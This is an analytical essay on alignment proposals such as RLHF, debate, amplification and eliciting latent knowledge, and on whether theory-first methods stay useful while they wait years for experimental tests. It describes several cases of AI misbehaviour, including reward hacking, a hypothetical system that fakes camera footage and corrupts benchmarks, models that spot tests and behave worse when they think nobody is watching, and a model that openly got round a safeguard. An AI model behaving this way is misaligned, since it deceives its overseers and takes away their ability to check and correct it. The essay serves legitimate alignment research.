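# How long alignment proposals wait for experimental tests, and whether the wait cancels their durability

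## What counts as proposing, testing and validating an alignment method

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at the Alignment Research Center, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an aligned AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers what a system tries to do, not how well it does it, so an aligned system can still make mistakes.

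Modern AI systems get much of their behaviour from training, which needs a signal, meaning a label or score that marks one output as better than another. In Go the rules supply the signal, but for most useful work people have to supply it. How hard that is depends on the task, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes several levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a person can do the task and the system learns by imitation, as in labelling images. At the next, nobody can demonstrate the task but people can recognise success, as with a backflip by a robot whose controls are unlike a human body's. At the hardest, people can neither perform the task nor tell whether an answer is right, because the answer is too hard to follow or contains a flaw too subtle to spot. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei,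 2018) puts economic policy and the security of a large computer network in this last group. It notes that one could score an economic policy by waiting several years and looking at growth, but that a system would learn very slowly from such feedback.

Weak models are mostly useful for tasks that ordinary human supervision can handle. As models improve, developers want to use them for tasks where that supervision fails. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. In this literature, the judge is the human or weaker model that decides whether an answer is right and so supplies the training signal.

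Developers who lack the right signal usually settle for a measurable proxy that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. An agent that maximises the ratings hard enough may fake good results or manipulate users into rating it highly. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. A fallible judge is also a proxy. If a wrong answer can persuade the judge, the reward signal contains an error, and a stronger model is more likely to find it.

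### Four lines of work

Christiano co-wrote the main papers on four well-known responses to these difficulties, which appeared between June 2017 and December 2021.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from human judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, asked which was better, fitted a reward model to the choices and trained an agent to maximise the predicted reward. RLHF belongs on the middle rung of the ladder because it needs people who can recognise good behaviour.

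Irving and colleagues proposed debate in May 2018. Two AI agents answer a question and then take turns arguing before a human judge, who picks the winner. Training rewards each agent for winning. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that an honest debater can therefore expose flaws the judge would have missed alone.

Iterated amplification followed in October 2018. A person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, passes these to copies of the current model and combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round. After enough rounds, the model should be able to answer questions the person could not answer alone.

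*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and chooses its actions by predicting what the camera will show. Under some plans, the diamond would be stolen and the camera would show a fake picture of it. A model that predicts the fake picture correctly has in some sense registered the tampering. The task, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is to train the model to report what it has registered.

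ELK names a problem, while the other three are procedures. When the Alignment Research Center announced the ELK report in *ARC's first technical report*, it called ELK an open problem and offered a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why it seems hard. The wait for a test of ELK therefore includes the time needed to find a procedure worth trying, whereas debate already had a procedure to try. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of training strategies in the ELK report, but they examine them on paper, as a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable case where it would fail, so they can reject a strategy without running an experiment.

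Debate and amplification are theory-first methods. Researchers chose them before there were experiments on realistic models, based on an argument that they should work for a wide range of AI systems. A tuned method is one that researchers choose and adjust according to what works on the models at hand. RLHF in 2017 was much closer to a tuned method. Christiano and colleagues modified their reward model in several ways that early experiments had shown to help, such as assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time.

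### Stages of testing

Talk of "testing" an alignment method covers at least four things, and they differ a good deal in what they can establish.

- A toy demonstration shows, on a simplified task, that the procedure can run. No humans or capable models fill the roles that matter.
- An assumption test is an experiment on the claim the method depends on, such as whether judges reach truer verdicts after a debate.
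- A training test trains a capable model with the method and compares it with a baseline.
- Validation is repeated success in training tests, under conditions close to those for which the researchers intend the method.

The main papers on debate and amplification both contain toy demonstrations. In the debate paper, two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, a small image classifier rather than a person, saw only the few pixels they revealed. A search procedure picked the players' moves, so they did not learn to debate. Irving and colleagues described debate in natural language as still only a proposal. The amplification experiments went further, because a neural network learned from the amplified signal and the researchers compared it with ordinary supervised learning. But a hard-coded algorithm stood in for the human, and the tasks were five puzzles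 that a computer could already solve. Christiano and colleagues said that these experiments gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

That question calls for an assumption test, as does debate's claim about lying and refuting, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter. Researchers can study much of it without AI by giving human debaters information that the judge lacks, so that extra knowledge substitutes for better reasoning. A good result would still fall short of a training test, because how well people judge debates doesn't establish two other things the case for debate needs. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, must find the honest way of playing and stay there, and the resulting agents must be about as strong as agents trained with no safety measures. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could spoil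 training: both agents become honest, they forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

RLHF went straight to the third stage. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons from human contractors to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots, then measured the results against those of agents that had access to the real score.

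Validation is harder to define because it depends on what the method is for. The 2017 version of RLHF was for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want, which are easy to set up in a laboratory. Debate is for systems more capable than their judges, but as Irving and colleagues pointed out in 2018, existing systems were mostly weaker than humans. Researchers also need to know the right answer to score an experiment, and they will not know it in the situation they are preparing for. They usually get round this by picking questions to which the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. How closely that resembles the real case is partly a matter of opinion, so two researchers could disagree about whether the same series of successful training tests amounts to validation.

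Deployment, the use of a method in a product, is separate from all four stages. A company can deploy a method because it improves today's product, without evidence that it works on models that have surpassed their judges. RLHF was in products within five years, but this is weak evidence about the top rung of the ladder. A method could also pass every test and never be deployed. Irving and colleagues warn that if agents need extra capacity to play the debate game, debate will produce weaker systems than other kinds of training, and developers will be less likely to use it.

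### When the clock starts and stops

The validation lag of a method is the time from its first public statement to a named stage of testing. The figure means very little unless the stage is given. Debate and amplification both have a lag of zero if we count to the first toy demonstration, because the paper that proposed each method included one. The lag for both is many years if we count to a training test with capable language models in the main roles. Someone could therefore accurately quote the first figure to argue that theory-first work gets tested promptly, or the second to argue that it doesn't.

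The starting date is also open to dispute. In a December 2014 blog post, Christiano described how a weak overseer could bootstrap to a smarter one with help from the system it was training. In January 2016 he posted an account of an idealised person who can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. His slides from January 2017 (Christiano, 2017) point to public code for an early bootstrapping scheme called ALBA. Counting from the 2014 post, the idea behind amplification was nearly four years old when its main paper came out. Debate shares some of this history, since Irving and colleagues found it while trying to understand amplification better. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in the ELK report that many researchers had pointed to similar problems over the previous ten years.

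Anyone who backdates amplification should also backdate RLHF, whose lag is then no longer zero. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, which dealt with much smaller problems and relied on hand-coded features. They also cite experiments on learning from real human feedback from as early as 2009. RLHF therefore took five years to reach a training test on the deep learning systems of its day if we count from the 2012 work, or eight if we count from the 2009 experiments. Counting from the four main papers is probably the fairest convention, because each set out a procedure (or, for ELK, a problem) in enough detail for outsiders to work on it, but it shortens RLHF's measured lag more than amplification's.

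### Durability

Durability, the main attraction of theory-first methods, is how long a method keeps working as models become more capable and as their architecture and training change. In his slides, Christiano set the goal of producing aligned versions of whatever AI systems turn out to work, and keeping them aligned "as the ingredients improve". In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues set a stricter standard: training strategies must work even in the worst case. They do not want to rely on putting more cameras in the vault, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat any number of them.

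A method can be durable in one respect and fragile in another. Researchers first tried the modern form of RLHF on networks that played games and moved simulated robots, and developers later applied it to language models. Growth in capability threatens it, because it relies on comparisons that are only as good as the people who make them. Debate doesn't restrict how the agents work internally. Irving and colleagues count this in its favour, and it is some reason to expect debate to survive a change of architecture. Whether debate would survive a large growth in capability depends on whether judges can still follow the arguments, and in 2018 nobody had evidence on that either way.

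A claim of durability is a forecast, and a long validation lag leaves it unchecked for years. Suppose that a tuned method will work for six more years and a theory-first method for twenty, but that convincing training tests of the theory-first method arrive only in year ten. From year seven until then, developers would have one method that no longer works and another with little experimental evidence behind it. If the systems most in need of supervision appear in those years, the extra durability may be of no use. Whether this makes the longer-lasting method the worse choice depends on how much a good argument can establish before the experiments are done.

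## The case for working out a method on paper before testing it

Paul Christiano has made the fullest case that a good argument can establish a great deal before any experiment. His *My research methodology* (2021) is about avoiding what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding this depend on detailed facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale, which nobody can check for systems that don't exist yet. Christiano therefore looks for an algorithm that would work however those facts turn out, and he is satisfied only when he can't tell any plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. The algorithm must also be competitive. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues take this to mean that it needs only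 slightly more computation than training the same system without the safeguard. Without this condition, one could always solve the problem by proposing a safe system that nobody would want to use.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano describes his own work as switching between two activities, thinking of an algorithm and thinking of how it might fail. These are the jobs of the builder and the breaker in the ELK report, where Christiano and colleagues set out a round as follows:

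1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a hypothetical case in which it might fail, including how the AI works internally.
3. The builder says what the trained system ought to do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad system that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder can challenge the story, usually by asking for more detail until a contradiction appears.

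If the story collapses, the breaker looks for another. If it holds, the builder has to repair the strategy or drop it.

Christiano treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it contradicts itself or something we know about the world, so the breaker does not have to show that the failure is likely. When every algorithm on his list has failed, he may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules out some of the stories, or try to combine them into a general argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case. He would count such an argument as a second kind of success. If an algorithm becomes precise and still has no failure story, the next step is to implement it and see how it works.

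Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) that the game is better seen as cooperative, though it sounds adversarial. Both players want to know which proposals are sound. One is mainly responsible for not rejecting a good proposal, and the other for not accepting a bad one.

### One round, on human feedback

Christiano's first example is a simple system that learns from human feedback. Like the AI guarding the diamond, it uses a model that predicts what its cameras will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for the plan whose predicted video would get the best rating.

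In the failure story, a model predicts the world better than the people rating its videos can. Some plans would give the system influence in ways that the model represents accurately but people can't see. The system could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a convincing fiction. That fiction can look better than any future the system could really bring about, so the search selects the plan that produces it.

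Christiano then adds detail to see whether the story remains plausible. The task might be to design a new computing cluster. The system chooses configuration files with security holes that people don't recognise, and sends a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. It then corrupts the benchmarks its developers use to measure the cluster's performance. None of this contradicts anything Christiano knows. He thought such reward hacking was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain and possibly a long way off. For his purposes, that was enough to reject plain human feedback. A company that wanted a better chatbot the following year would have learned very little from this round.

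The next proposal adds AI assistants that help people evaluate plans, as in amplification and debate, and Christiano has a failure story for that whole family too. He then considers imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also lets them predict the data. In his first failure story for this proposal, an AI predicts everything by simulating atoms, and the search leaves out the facts connecting atoms to things people care about because these facts would not improve the AI's predictions. The story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano replaced the atoms with concepts that are merely simpler than ours or alien to us, and the difficulty came back. The builder's challenge made the breaker correct the story, even though the breaker won in the end.

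### What Christiano hopes to gain

Speed is one advantage. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and Christiano and colleagues say they can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. A reader of *My research methodology* objected that the claim is misleading, because accepting an algorithm means ruling out every plausible way it could fail, which seems to require understanding its behaviour. Christiano replied that researchers can move fast until they reach an algorithm whose failures are hard to imagine, and that they were a long way from that point. I think the claim therefore applies only to the early stages, when most of the work is rejecting bad ideas.

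Working on paper also lets researchers check a method against simple or extreme cases, since an algorithm that should always work should work in those too. No real network will reason as neatly as the ones in these imagined cases, but Christiano says he has never seen an alignment scheme that needs a model's thinking to be complicated in order to work. A scheme that fails on simple reasoning will therefore probably fail on messy reasoning. He accepts that a scheme could pass the simple cases and fail later.

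Researchers who judge methods by unrealistic cases risk rejecting some that would have worked on every network anyone actually builds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, pressed this objection in a comment on Demski's post. Suppose developers reward an agent for approaching a diamond. It might come to value diamonds, or it might model the feedback process and aim for good feedback. Turner thinks the outcome depends on details of training that experiments could help settle now. In his view, the breaker tends to assume the bad outcome and push researchers towards increasingly contorted schemes. Demski replied that running an experiment can be the builder's next move, but he doubted that observations of today's networks carry over to highly capable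 ones. The disagreement seems to me to depend mainly on whether they do, which the builder–breaker procedure can't settle.

The remaining advantage is durability. Christiano argues that an algorithm that works across a very wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working even though nobody knows what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, compares this kind of reasoning to cryptography. Cryptographers who want private communication assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false. They do so because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier situations, while the reverse may not be true.

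Shlegeris also warns against confusing different reasons for assuming the worst. A misaligned AI would search for gaps in its overseers' defences, so closing only some of them achieves little. The training process doesn't search for gaps, so if half the models it might produce were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. A possible bad model that training would almost never produce is therefore a weak reason to reject a method, unless the aim is a solution that works in every case.

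### Why not wait for better models?

Christiano and colleagues fear that a strategy which works for human-level AI may break down soon after AI passes that level, before anyone can develop another. Any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people has this weakness. It could work well for years and then fail quickly once systems become superhuman in some key domain. Until then, models may be too weak for researchers to study the failure or get a clear warning of it. Researchers could have only a short period when the experiments are feasible and the results still arrive in time, and faster AI progress would shorten it.

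Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, puts a 20–30% chance on existing methods breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He expects that slowing things down would then gain months or years rather than decades, and that immediate threats would take up much of people's attention. AI systems would help with the research, but people might struggle to judge unfamiliar proposals quickly enough to trust them. He concludes that people should do some of the thinking in advance.

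Christiano doesn't expect the breakdown itself to be very instructive either. He gives the example of a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get reward. In his view, a model that tried to take over the US government could be doing much the same thing with more ability. His argument has changed somewhat since 2021, when the worry was that warnings might come too late. By 2026, he thought several years of evidence had already made reward-seeking look more likely, and his case for theory now depends more on the chance that known remedies will run out.

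Christiano argues that people can think usefully ahead, citing a post he wrote in 2016, before the transformer architecture existed, that he considers a good description of AI in 2026. In it, he imagined that a variant of reinforcement learning would train large neural networks, coupled to mechanisms such as memory and attention, to human-level cognition. This supports his case, though he is judging his own forecast, and someone could predict future AI correctly without having an alignment method that works on it.

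### The odds and the concessions

In 2021 Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to work, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story of how it fails. The chance of finding one that actually works is presumably lower. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered.

He acknowledges that much of his optimism is intuition. Problems in theoretical computer science, he says, surprisingly often yield either a solution or a clear account of why there isn't one, and modern machine learning largely uses simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well. He also feels that egregious misalignment ought to be avoidable, just as a programmer ought to be able to stop a malicious zip file from taking over a computer. Critics in the comments were unconvinced. In reply to a comparison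 with bridges, which rarely collapse when they are finished, one said that nobody can yet sketch an alignment "bridge" that would stay up.

Christiano expected applied work to eventually exceed theory by orders of magnitude, even if theorists found a really good algorithm. Engineers would have to write and debug the code, collect data and deal with differences between the paper version and real training. They would also have to measure what theory leaves open, such as whether the aligned version costs 1.01 times as much as the ordinary one or 101 times. He wanted theory and applied work to run in parallel, partly because experiments might reveal something nobody had thought of and partly because the theoretical insights might never come.

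Christiano estimated in 2026 that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. This estimate is for a particular research programme with a deadline, so it doesn't show a fall from 25–50%. However, Christiano, the best-known advocate of starting on paper, is asking for a small share of the field's effort. He says that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016, and that building it should now be the large majority of alignment work, with a bit of effort going to fundamentally new methods.

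### How much survival on paper proves

An algorithm that has survived every failure story people can think of may still fail in a way they haven't thought of. Christiano agrees, and doesn't expect a proof of safety. He thinks the best realistic outcome is a set of convincing arguments plus some years of failed attempts to break the algorithm.

Christiano's own experience with amplification suggests those years may be necessary. Until mid-2017 he thought it plausible that something like it would work without too many big changes. By early 2018, months before the main paper appeared, he thought it needed more fundamental ingredients. But Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that people had raised much the same kind of difficulty around 2016. Christiano said a related problem should have been obvious in advance, but that too many things might have been broken for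 each to get the attention it deserved. If someone this committed to finding flaws can take a year or more to act on a known objection, a few months without a failure story is not much evidence of durability.

Christiano also cites the early days of cryptography as a precedent, because cryptographers started with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at precise definitions of security. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked in the comments why the analogy didn't make Christiano a lot more pessimistic. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a practical system's security proof doesn't cover, and that as far as he knew, nobody expects such proofs to cover every attack. As an example, he guessed that someone already knew of a material weakness in the security proof for SSH, a protocol for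 logging in securely to remote computers, when compared with a modern implementation. He also wasn't sure the analogy held, since alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary than about defending against one.

I think this reply supports the breaker's role more than the builder's. It suggests that determined critics can find most weaknesses, which is encouraging. But with a security proof, we at least know which attacks are ruled out. The exchange between builder and breaker has no such boundary, so the breaker can raise any objection, and nobody can say exactly what a surviving algorithm is safe against. Shlegeris's step from hard cases to easy ones has a similar limit. An eavesdropper who can only listen can at worst hear every message, so a method that defeats one who hears everything defeats all the others. Alignment researchers have no comparable worst AI to design against,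 and a failure they haven't imagined need not be a milder version of one they have.

Cryptography bears directly on ARC's current research, which aims to work out from a network's weights how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting to see it happen. A researcher at ARC notes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that most cryptographers believe one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes to address this by watching the training process and recording structure as it forms. Worst-case reasoning thus exposed an obstacle and suggested a way round it before anyone had built the full system. ARC can already test some components, including an algorithm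 that estimates the average output of simple networks, averaged over random weights, more efficiently than sampling does. But parts of the plan still lack a mathematical definition, and the researcher expects it to be years before ARC can test its techniques for specifying good behaviour.

Christiano would not deploy a surviving algorithm on the safety argument alone, at least where failure could be catastrophic. He told Dai that he would want people to attack it with hostile inputs, to make the training procedure as bad as they could without violating the argument's assumptions, and to test the key claims one by one. Some of those results might last. He argues that if a claim is only that models can do a certain task easily enough, a success with 2021 models makes it likely that later models can do it too. A claim that a model will stay honest as it becomes more capable is much harder to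 settle with the models available at the time.

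## The case that an untested method cannot be called durable

Critics of theory-first work argue that if researchers can't use existing models to settle whether a method will last, nobody is entitled to call it durable, and researchers would do better to work on things they can check. The large AI companies mostly hold some version of this view. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the space of possible AI systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore easily by reasoning alone. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it treats safety as a science and learns from "iterative deployment", which means releasing successive models and studying what happens. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) reports that a Google DeepMind team studying the inner workings of neural networks has given up its ambition to reverse-engineer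 them and now measures its progress by experiments on proxy tasks.

None of these companies rejects theory outright, and Anthropic says good experiments often make better theory possible. The empiricist case combines four arguments of varying strength.

### Theory needs observations to build on

An argument about future AI has many steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the conclusion wrong. If each of ten steps has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. With twenty steps it is about 12%. Regular experiments catch errors along the way, so experimenters rarely have to rely on a long series of unchecked steps.

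The history of technology gives this view some support. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712 and James Watt made it far more efficient in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot began to explain its limits only in the 1820s. People can be slow to reason even from obvious facts. Anyone could have noticed that offspring resemble their parents and that some animals leave more offspring than others, yet the theory of natural selection came only with Darwin and Wallace.

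However, theory can guide later work once it has enough evidence to build on. James Clerk Maxwell's account of electromagnetism in the 1860s built on decades of experiments, and it then guided the engineers who developed radio. Alignment theorists also have some observations to build on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI, publishes a series of essays in which contributors speak only for themselves. One of them, *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, cites the last 50,000 years of life on Earth as evidence that more intelligent minds have a strategic advantage over less intelligent ones. Building a superhuman AI would test this claim further, but people who expect that experiment to be fatal have no obligation to run it.

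This reply supports broad claims about danger. It gives much weaker support to a claim that a particular training method would remove the danger, because the fact that humans drove some animals to extinction is not evidence about whether a judge can follow a debate.

### Paper arguments may idealise the wrong features

Theoretical reasoning requires simplification, and it is hard to know in advance which details matter. Anthropic gives an example from the history of neural networks, which learn through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. Theory led researchers to focus on the wrong problem. They long assumed that a network might get stuck at a local minimum, a setting that no small adjustment improves although better settings exist elsewhere, but they did not foresee adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a network to make serious errors.

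Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about alignment in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He is responding to an old argument that a model trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and will therefore seek it. He thinks this argument assumes the model coherently pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests that models instead absorb a wide range of humanlike personas from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these. Readers disagree about whether theorists ever relied on the assumption of a single goal. Some accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, but a commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* rejected the accusation.

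Amodei's best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, and explaining that this would help the researchers understand their environments. Someone reasoning from first principles would probably not have found that remedy.

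Simple methods can also beat sophisticated ones. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, where directly adjusting the network's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. But reverse-engineering networks was already experimental work, so this example supports testing against concrete tasks and only indirectly supports distrusting theory.

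A defender of theory-first methods can accept all of this. Christiano wants an algorithm that works whether a model has a single goal or many personas, so finding out that today's models have personas refutes a forecast about AI but not the algorithm. Amodei himself concludes that models can go wrong in many strange ways, which is a reason to want methods that don't assume they will fail in one particular way.

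The empiricist can again object that worst-case reasoning rejects too much. Computer scientists know of no fast algorithm that finds the shortest route through every possible set of cities, and most believe that none exists. Delivery companies still plan good routes, because they don't need to handle every possible set. And no one has proved that debate or ELK can't work for the networks people build.

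### False ideas can survive when nothing refutes them

When several theories fit the few available observations equally well, a field tends to split into schools. Each school refines its own arguments and attacks the others. Decades later the same questions are still open, though the work may feel like progress to those involved.

Nora Belrose (2023) argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research done before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 has aged badly. Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, she says, so they worked on theory and the occasional toy experiment. She says that MIRI has since admitted that its own efforts failed, and that researchers now widely regard Stuart Russell's "assistance game" programme, in which an AI has to learn what a person wants, as mostly irrelevant to deep learning. She is similarly critical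 of the core argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She thinks this work may even have done net harm by spreading ideas such as that AI systems will rigidly maximise some fixed measure of utility.

Belrose's examples don't include debate or amplification, which date from the same period, and elsewhere in the essay she says that scalable oversight shows promise. Her evidence against Russell's programme is a review by one of his former students and some comments by Alex Turner. If those critics are right, researchers discarded a bad idea by arguing about it, as the breaker does in Christiano's game. This may have taken longer than an experiment would have, and the losing side can carry on more easily after an argument than after a failed experiment. Her history is therefore better evidence that theorists correct their mistakes slowly than that they can't correct them at all.

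### An untried method has no known lifespan

A method has to work before it can last, and one that nobody has used to train a capable model may not work at all. Its supporters can claim only that if it works, it will keep working for a long time.

That condition can remove the whole advantage. Suppose again that a tuned method will last six years and a theory-first method twenty, but that the theory-first method has only a 25% chance of working at all. Its expected lifespan is then five years, and it would need at least a 30% chance to match the tuned method. Without training tests, any estimate of that chance is a guess. Anthropic adds that debate can work only on large models, so nobody could have measured its chance of working when the idea was new.

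This seems to be the hardest of the four arguments to answer, but it is also a problem for tuned methods. A record of success shows only how long a method has lasted so far, and OpenAI concedes that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Empiricists also sometimes use argument to predict how long a method will last. In a 2023 passage that MIRI's essay quotes, OpenAI wrote that techniques such as RLHF "will not scale to superintelligence", because people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. No experiment had shown this, since no such system existed. OpenAI reasoned from how RLHF works, and people conclude in the same way that debate would last longer. Anyone who accepts the forecast about RLHF can't dismiss the one about debate merely because it rests on argument.

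However, it is easier to show that a method will fail than that it will last, because showing failure only requires finding one necessary part that will fail, while showing durability requires being right about every part.

### When experiments miss the failure

The main reply to the empiricists is that experiments on today's models may not reveal the failures that matter. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) develops this argument. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that works for alignment, Wentworth argues, humanity will probably survive anyway, so people who want to reduce the risk should mostly study the cases where it fails. It could fail because capabilities jump so suddenly that there is no second try, or because a model behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic causes are more robust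 reasons to expect failure.

One failure Wentworth describes is training that hides problems instead of fixing them. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the software keeps failing. RLHF works the same way because it rewards whatever looks good to a human rater. It fixes some of the problems that raters notice and reinforces those they consistently overlook. This can happen even with weak models, and it is why Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods.

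Another problem is that testers don't know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm emerged only after decades of widespread use, so a laboratory trial would not have revealed it. Wentworth also imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the procedure is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right, even after hearing them argue. This example counts against debate as well as trial and error.

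Wentworth's conclusion about where to work follows only with a further premise about how much progress is possible there. Feedback also comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes improve the feedback on a problem where it is poor. The failure of trial and error also doesn't show that reasoning on paper would succeed, since the lord could not have checked a written theory of explosives either.

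Anthropic accepts much of the worry. It wrote in 2023 that some serious problems might arise only in very advanced AI, and that a hopeless situation might look hopeful until then. Its approach is to deliberately train traits such as deception into small models and study them before they become dangerous. These experiments can show whether a method detects deception that researchers put there, but they leave open whether deception that arises by itself would look the same.

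More recent evidence makes the worry less speculative. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internals to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Ordinary testing had therefore made the model look better than it was. But an experiment revealed this, so the result also supports the empiricists' case.

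OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which iteration apparently worked. During limited internal use, a model built for very long tasks took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. This is the company's own account. The episode is good evidence that developers can respond to failures they see, but much weaker evidence that they would notice a model hiding what it was doing, since in at least one incident the model openly stated that it was getting round a safeguard.

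Using deployment as an experiment also exposes other people to the result. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, saw a subtle shift in the company's 2025 statement towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The MIRI essay puts the burden of proof on the developer. Both objections limit how far developers can rely on finding failures after release, though neither makes a theory-first method more likely to work.

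### Where the two sides part

Christiano wants experiments and Anthropic wants some theory, so their disagreement is mostly about four matters of fact.

Estimates of the wait for tests differ, partly because they end at different stages of testing. The cause of the delay matters as much as its length. If models were simply too weak to fill the roles in a debate, we can infer little from the wait about the quality of the idea. The delay is more damaging if the argument was too vague to suggest an experiment. Researchers may also have been able to run the tests earlier but preferred work that gave quicker results.

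It is also unclear whether people will notice the failures of tuned methods in time. Belrose expects each generation of AI to be only modestly more capable than the last, which would let developers use well-tested models to help align new ones. The MIRI essay objects that continuous progress can still be fast, since OpenAI itself expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years. Even slow progress would not help much if training had taught models to hide their faults.

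How much trust an untested argument deserves depends on whether experiments keep finding the failures that theorists described or important ones that they missed. Anthropic's cheating experiment is a mixed result. Christiano had expected reward hacking years earlier, but nothing in his argument suggested that permission to cheat would limit the damage.

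## AI safety via debate, from the 2018 proposal to training experiments in 2026

Researchers have run experiments on debate for more than eight years. The early ones tested only whether hearing a debate helps a judge. Experiments that trained language models to debate first appeared in 2023, and the most thorough dates from August 2026.

### How the game works

In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters each give an opening answer, then argue in a fixed number of short statements. Irving and colleagues suggested telling the judge to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so anything that raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, because the researchers didn't want to reward a model for defending something false. After training, developers can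 use the opening answers without running the debate.

Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska, the other proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The debater for Alaska points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The debater for Bali replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each reply has to answer the last statement, and a debater who switches to a new destination loses, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers.

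The full case for either place is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows a single path through it. If both sides choose their strongest reply at every step, the result is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur at Go who watches two professionals play can learn from the final score who is probably stronger, without understanding the moves.

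### What perfect debaters could establish

Irving and colleagues made this idea more precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

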